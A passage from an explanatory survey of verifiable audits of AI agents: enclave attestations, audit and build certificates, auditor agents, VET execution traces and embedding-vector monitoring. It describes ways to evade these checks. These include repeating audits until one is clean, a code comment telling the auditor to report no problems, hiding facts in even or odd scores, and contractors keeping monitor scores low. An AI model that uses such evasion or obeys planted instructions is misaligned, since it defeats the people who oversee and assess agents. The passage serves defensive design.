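4. The enclave signs a credential with the model's answer, the configuration and the source of the code. Bob can show this to Alice, who can check it without contacting the enclave.

The prompt is public and in plain language, so Alice can read what the model had to look for. The attestation shows that this model, with this prompt, produced this answer from data at the stated source, but not that the answer is right. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the general point that an enclave runs whatever code it receives, so attestation can't show that an agent's intent is legitimate.

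Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip with enclave features. Google's cloud checks the hardware evidence and signs the attestation, so Alice relies on Google as well as the chipmakers.

### Tying the verdict to the running agent

Alice also needs to know that Bob's service runs the code that the model inspected. Allen and colleagues propose comparing the code's hash in the audit with the hash in the running program's attestation. For most software, however, the source code that the auditor reads has a different hash from the finished program.

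Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, fills this gap with a second certificate. One enclave audits the source code, and another builds the program from it, a step that Imamura takes from earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues. The assessor compares these certificates with a fresh attestation from the running agent. In the following example, the hashes are shortened to two characters:

| Evidence | Source code | Build settings | Program | Verdict |
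|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit certificate | 5e | c2 | | No problems found |
| Build certificate | 5e | c2 | 9a | |
| Attestation of the running agent | | | 9a | |

The first two rows share the hashes 5e and c2, and the last two share 9a. The running program therefore comes from the audited code, although the assessor has seen neither the program nor the code. If Bob deployed a different program, its attestation would show a different hash. If he audited different code, the first two rows wouldn't match.

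The programs that audit and build must also be public, since otherwise the assessor would be trusting another unknown hash. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) applies the same requirement to enclave programs that forward requests to AI models. Users should be able to rebuild the program from published source code and find the resulting hash in a public log.

This chain covers the program at launch, but not the skill and memory files that an agent edits later. Imamura describes a Linux component that records the hash of each file opened in a protected virtual machine. This record comes from the system that runs the agent, unlike a Merkle root that the contractor calculates itself. An assessor could use the record to check that every skill file the agent loads has passed an audit. Each edited file would need another audit before the agent could use it.

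Imamura's proof of concept shows that an enclave can tie an audit result to a piece of code. It ran Bandit, a conventional tool that scans Python code for security flaws, so it provides no evidence on how well a language model would judge that code.

### How a bad agent can still pass

A developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises assessors to decide in advance which audit settings they will accept. This prevents the developer from choosing an easy test, but the developer can still repeat a hard one until it gives a clean verdict, because language models may answer the same question differently each time. If an auditor overlooks a backdoor in one run out of five, and the runs are independent, a developer who tries ten times has an 89% chance of at least one clean verdict.

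The assessor can avoid this by starting the audit itself. In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), the assessor sends questions to an auditor agent in an enclave. The auditor can list, search and read the owner's files, but can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Before the audit, the owner must submit a hash of every file, and the auditor aborts if a file no longer matches its hash. The owner can't hide a failed audit from the assessor that started it, but can still rehearse the audit in advance because the auditor's program is public.

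Rowstron tested the auditor on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, using Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the model and an emulated enclave. The first two questions asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. When the assessor had the right paper, five answers were not the expected "yes", and Rowstron judged these to be correct observations about the code. When the assessor had a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were "no". Each audit with the right paper took about 20 to 85 minutes.

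The auditor was less consistent on matters of judgement. Three further questions asked whether the code seemed complete, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers shouldn't depend on the paper, but 18 of 63 (29%) changed between the two rounds. Rowstron puts the share at under 20%, apparently counting all five questions. Many of the changes were in borderline cases, so a contractor whose code is borderline could get either verdict.

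The repositories contained ordinary research code, so these results provide little evidence about code written to deceive an auditor. Allen and colleagues list such deception as an open research question. Breckenridge and colleagues studied deception with Amazon purchase histories, where a person can buy things to look like an expert on a type of product. A modest budget was enough to change the model's rating noticeably, and a developer could rewrite code to look safe without buying anything.

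The developer can also use prompt injection, for example by writing a code comment instructing the auditor to report no problems. Rowstron concedes that the auditor can't avoid reading such text. His system keeps a signed record of everything the auditor read, so a developer who plants instructions leaves proof of it. The assessor can also ask whether any file contains text addressed to an automated reviewer.

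The detailed record is encrypted for the developer, however, so the assessor can't open it without the developer's help. It is useful mainly if the assessor already has suspicions and a contract or court can force the developer to open it. That threat may deter an established company but won't deter an anonymous agent that can disappear.

Attacks on the hardware can defeat all these checks. Breckenridge and colleagues cite attacks that forged attestations on AMD processors, and others that let a malicious host read and change protected memory on Intel ones. Someone with physical access to a machine may also be able to extract the key that signs attestations, which would let a contractor sign any verdict it liked. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore assume that a reputable cloud provider runs the machine, and require verifiers to reject outdated platforms. An assessor should be especially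 wary of an enclave on the contractor's own premises.

### What the questions reveal

As with range proofs whose bounds the assessor can choose, a series of yes-or-no questions could extract a secret, so Rowstron limits the number of questions. Each answer is one of four options, so it carries at most two bits, and 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron considers this too little to recover a 256-bit key, but the owner must also limit the number of sessions, because an assessor who asked a yes-or-no question about each bit could recover the key in seven sessions. Limiting questions doesn't protect short secrets, since one question can reveal whether a certain firm is among the contractor's clients.

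The choice of model creates another way for private information to leak. Breckenridge and colleagues consider a party that trains a model to hide private facts in answers that look normal. If an audit produced a score from 0 to 100, the model could give an even score when the code mentions a certain client and an odd one when it doesn't. The fewer answers the system allows, the less such a model can reveal. Allowing only "pass" or "fail" leaves almost no room to hide facts, but it also prevents an honest assessor from learning how serious a problem is.

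### When the model runs elsewhere

Even a perfect audit of a contractor's code may cover only a small part of what determines its behaviour. Many agents consist of a fairly small program that sends prompts to a language model on another company's servers and acts on the answers. An enclave on the contractor's machine can attest to that program but not to the remote model. The model provider would have to attest to the model, and the contractor can't make it do so. If the provider updates the model, the agent may behave differently even though its code and hash stay the same.

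*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, which is that the host, the party that runs an agent, can replace the model or alter its answers and present the result as the agent's own work. VET stands for verifiable execution traces, records of an agent's steps that others can check. Each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and how to verify each. The agent's identity is a hash of this document, so switching models would change the identity.

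Grigor and colleagues estimate that a zero-knowledge proof takes 100 to 10,000 times as much work as the original computation, which is again too slow for a large model. Repeating the computation on several machines is expensive and requires the model to give the same answer each time. Grigor and colleagues therefore verify the conversation with the model instead of its computation, in one of two ways.

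The first is an enclave that passes messages between the host and the provider and attests to what each sent. It adds almost no overhead, but it handles the messages in plain text, so a flaw in the enclave could expose them. The second is a *Web Proof*, in which an independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection. Neither the host nor the notary can complete the connection alone, but only the host can read the messages. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation, and the host can later reveal selected parts, such as the model's answer but not the password for the service. Using a Web Proof typically takes less than three times as long as a direct request. In a trading agent, Grigor and colleagues used Web Proofs for the model and an enclave for public price data.

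Either method can show that an answer came from the stated provider, but not which model the provider ran, because VET assumes that the provider is honest. If the host keeps the whole prompt secret, the assessor also can't rule out that the host used it to dictate the answer. The host could ask the same question five times and present only the most convenient reply, since the guarantees cover only the results that it delivers. VET makes it harder to fake an agent's output, but doesn't show whether the agent is trustworthy.

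### Plain text, cheating and accuracy

When an audit uses a remote model, the model's provider receives whatever the auditor reads, even though the assessor never sees the code. Rowstron's auditor could use a small model inside the enclave, but his tests used a remote one because it was more capable. The trade-off between privacy and capability is smaller when the enclave includes a graphics chip that can run a larger model, as in Breckenridge and colleagues' prototype.

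| | VAIL | Audit with the model in the enclave | Audit with a remote model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the files, apart from their owner | The embedding provider, if the model is remote | Nobody, unless the enclave fails | The model's provider |
| What others receive | 4,096 numbers per edit for the server, a score for the assessor | A verdict | A verdict |
| Main ways to cheat | Evaluate a clean copy or send a false vector | Show only favourable audits, or write code that misleads the auditor | Rehearse with the public auditor, or write code that misleads it |
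| Evidence on accuracy | 91.2% on 68 synthetic edits | Tests on financial data | Rejected all 21 mismatches between paper and code, but wavered on quality |

No study in the table compares the methods on the same files. The closest comparison is the test in which GPT-5.4 got all 68 edits right and the trait vector got 62. VAIL loses accuracy because it scores a vector instead of reading the text, so protecting privacy doesn't require that loss. A capable enough model in an enclave could read the edits and release only a verdict.

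Leshin and colleagues add that the vector is fast and always gives the same score for the same edit, which makes it suitable for monitoring many agents continuously. They suggest a language model for high-stakes or irreversible decisions. An assessor could combine the two by scoring every edit with the vector and sending the suspicious ones to a language model in an enclave for an audit. It should also send some edits chosen at random, because a contractor that has learned to keep its scores low would otherwise never be audited.
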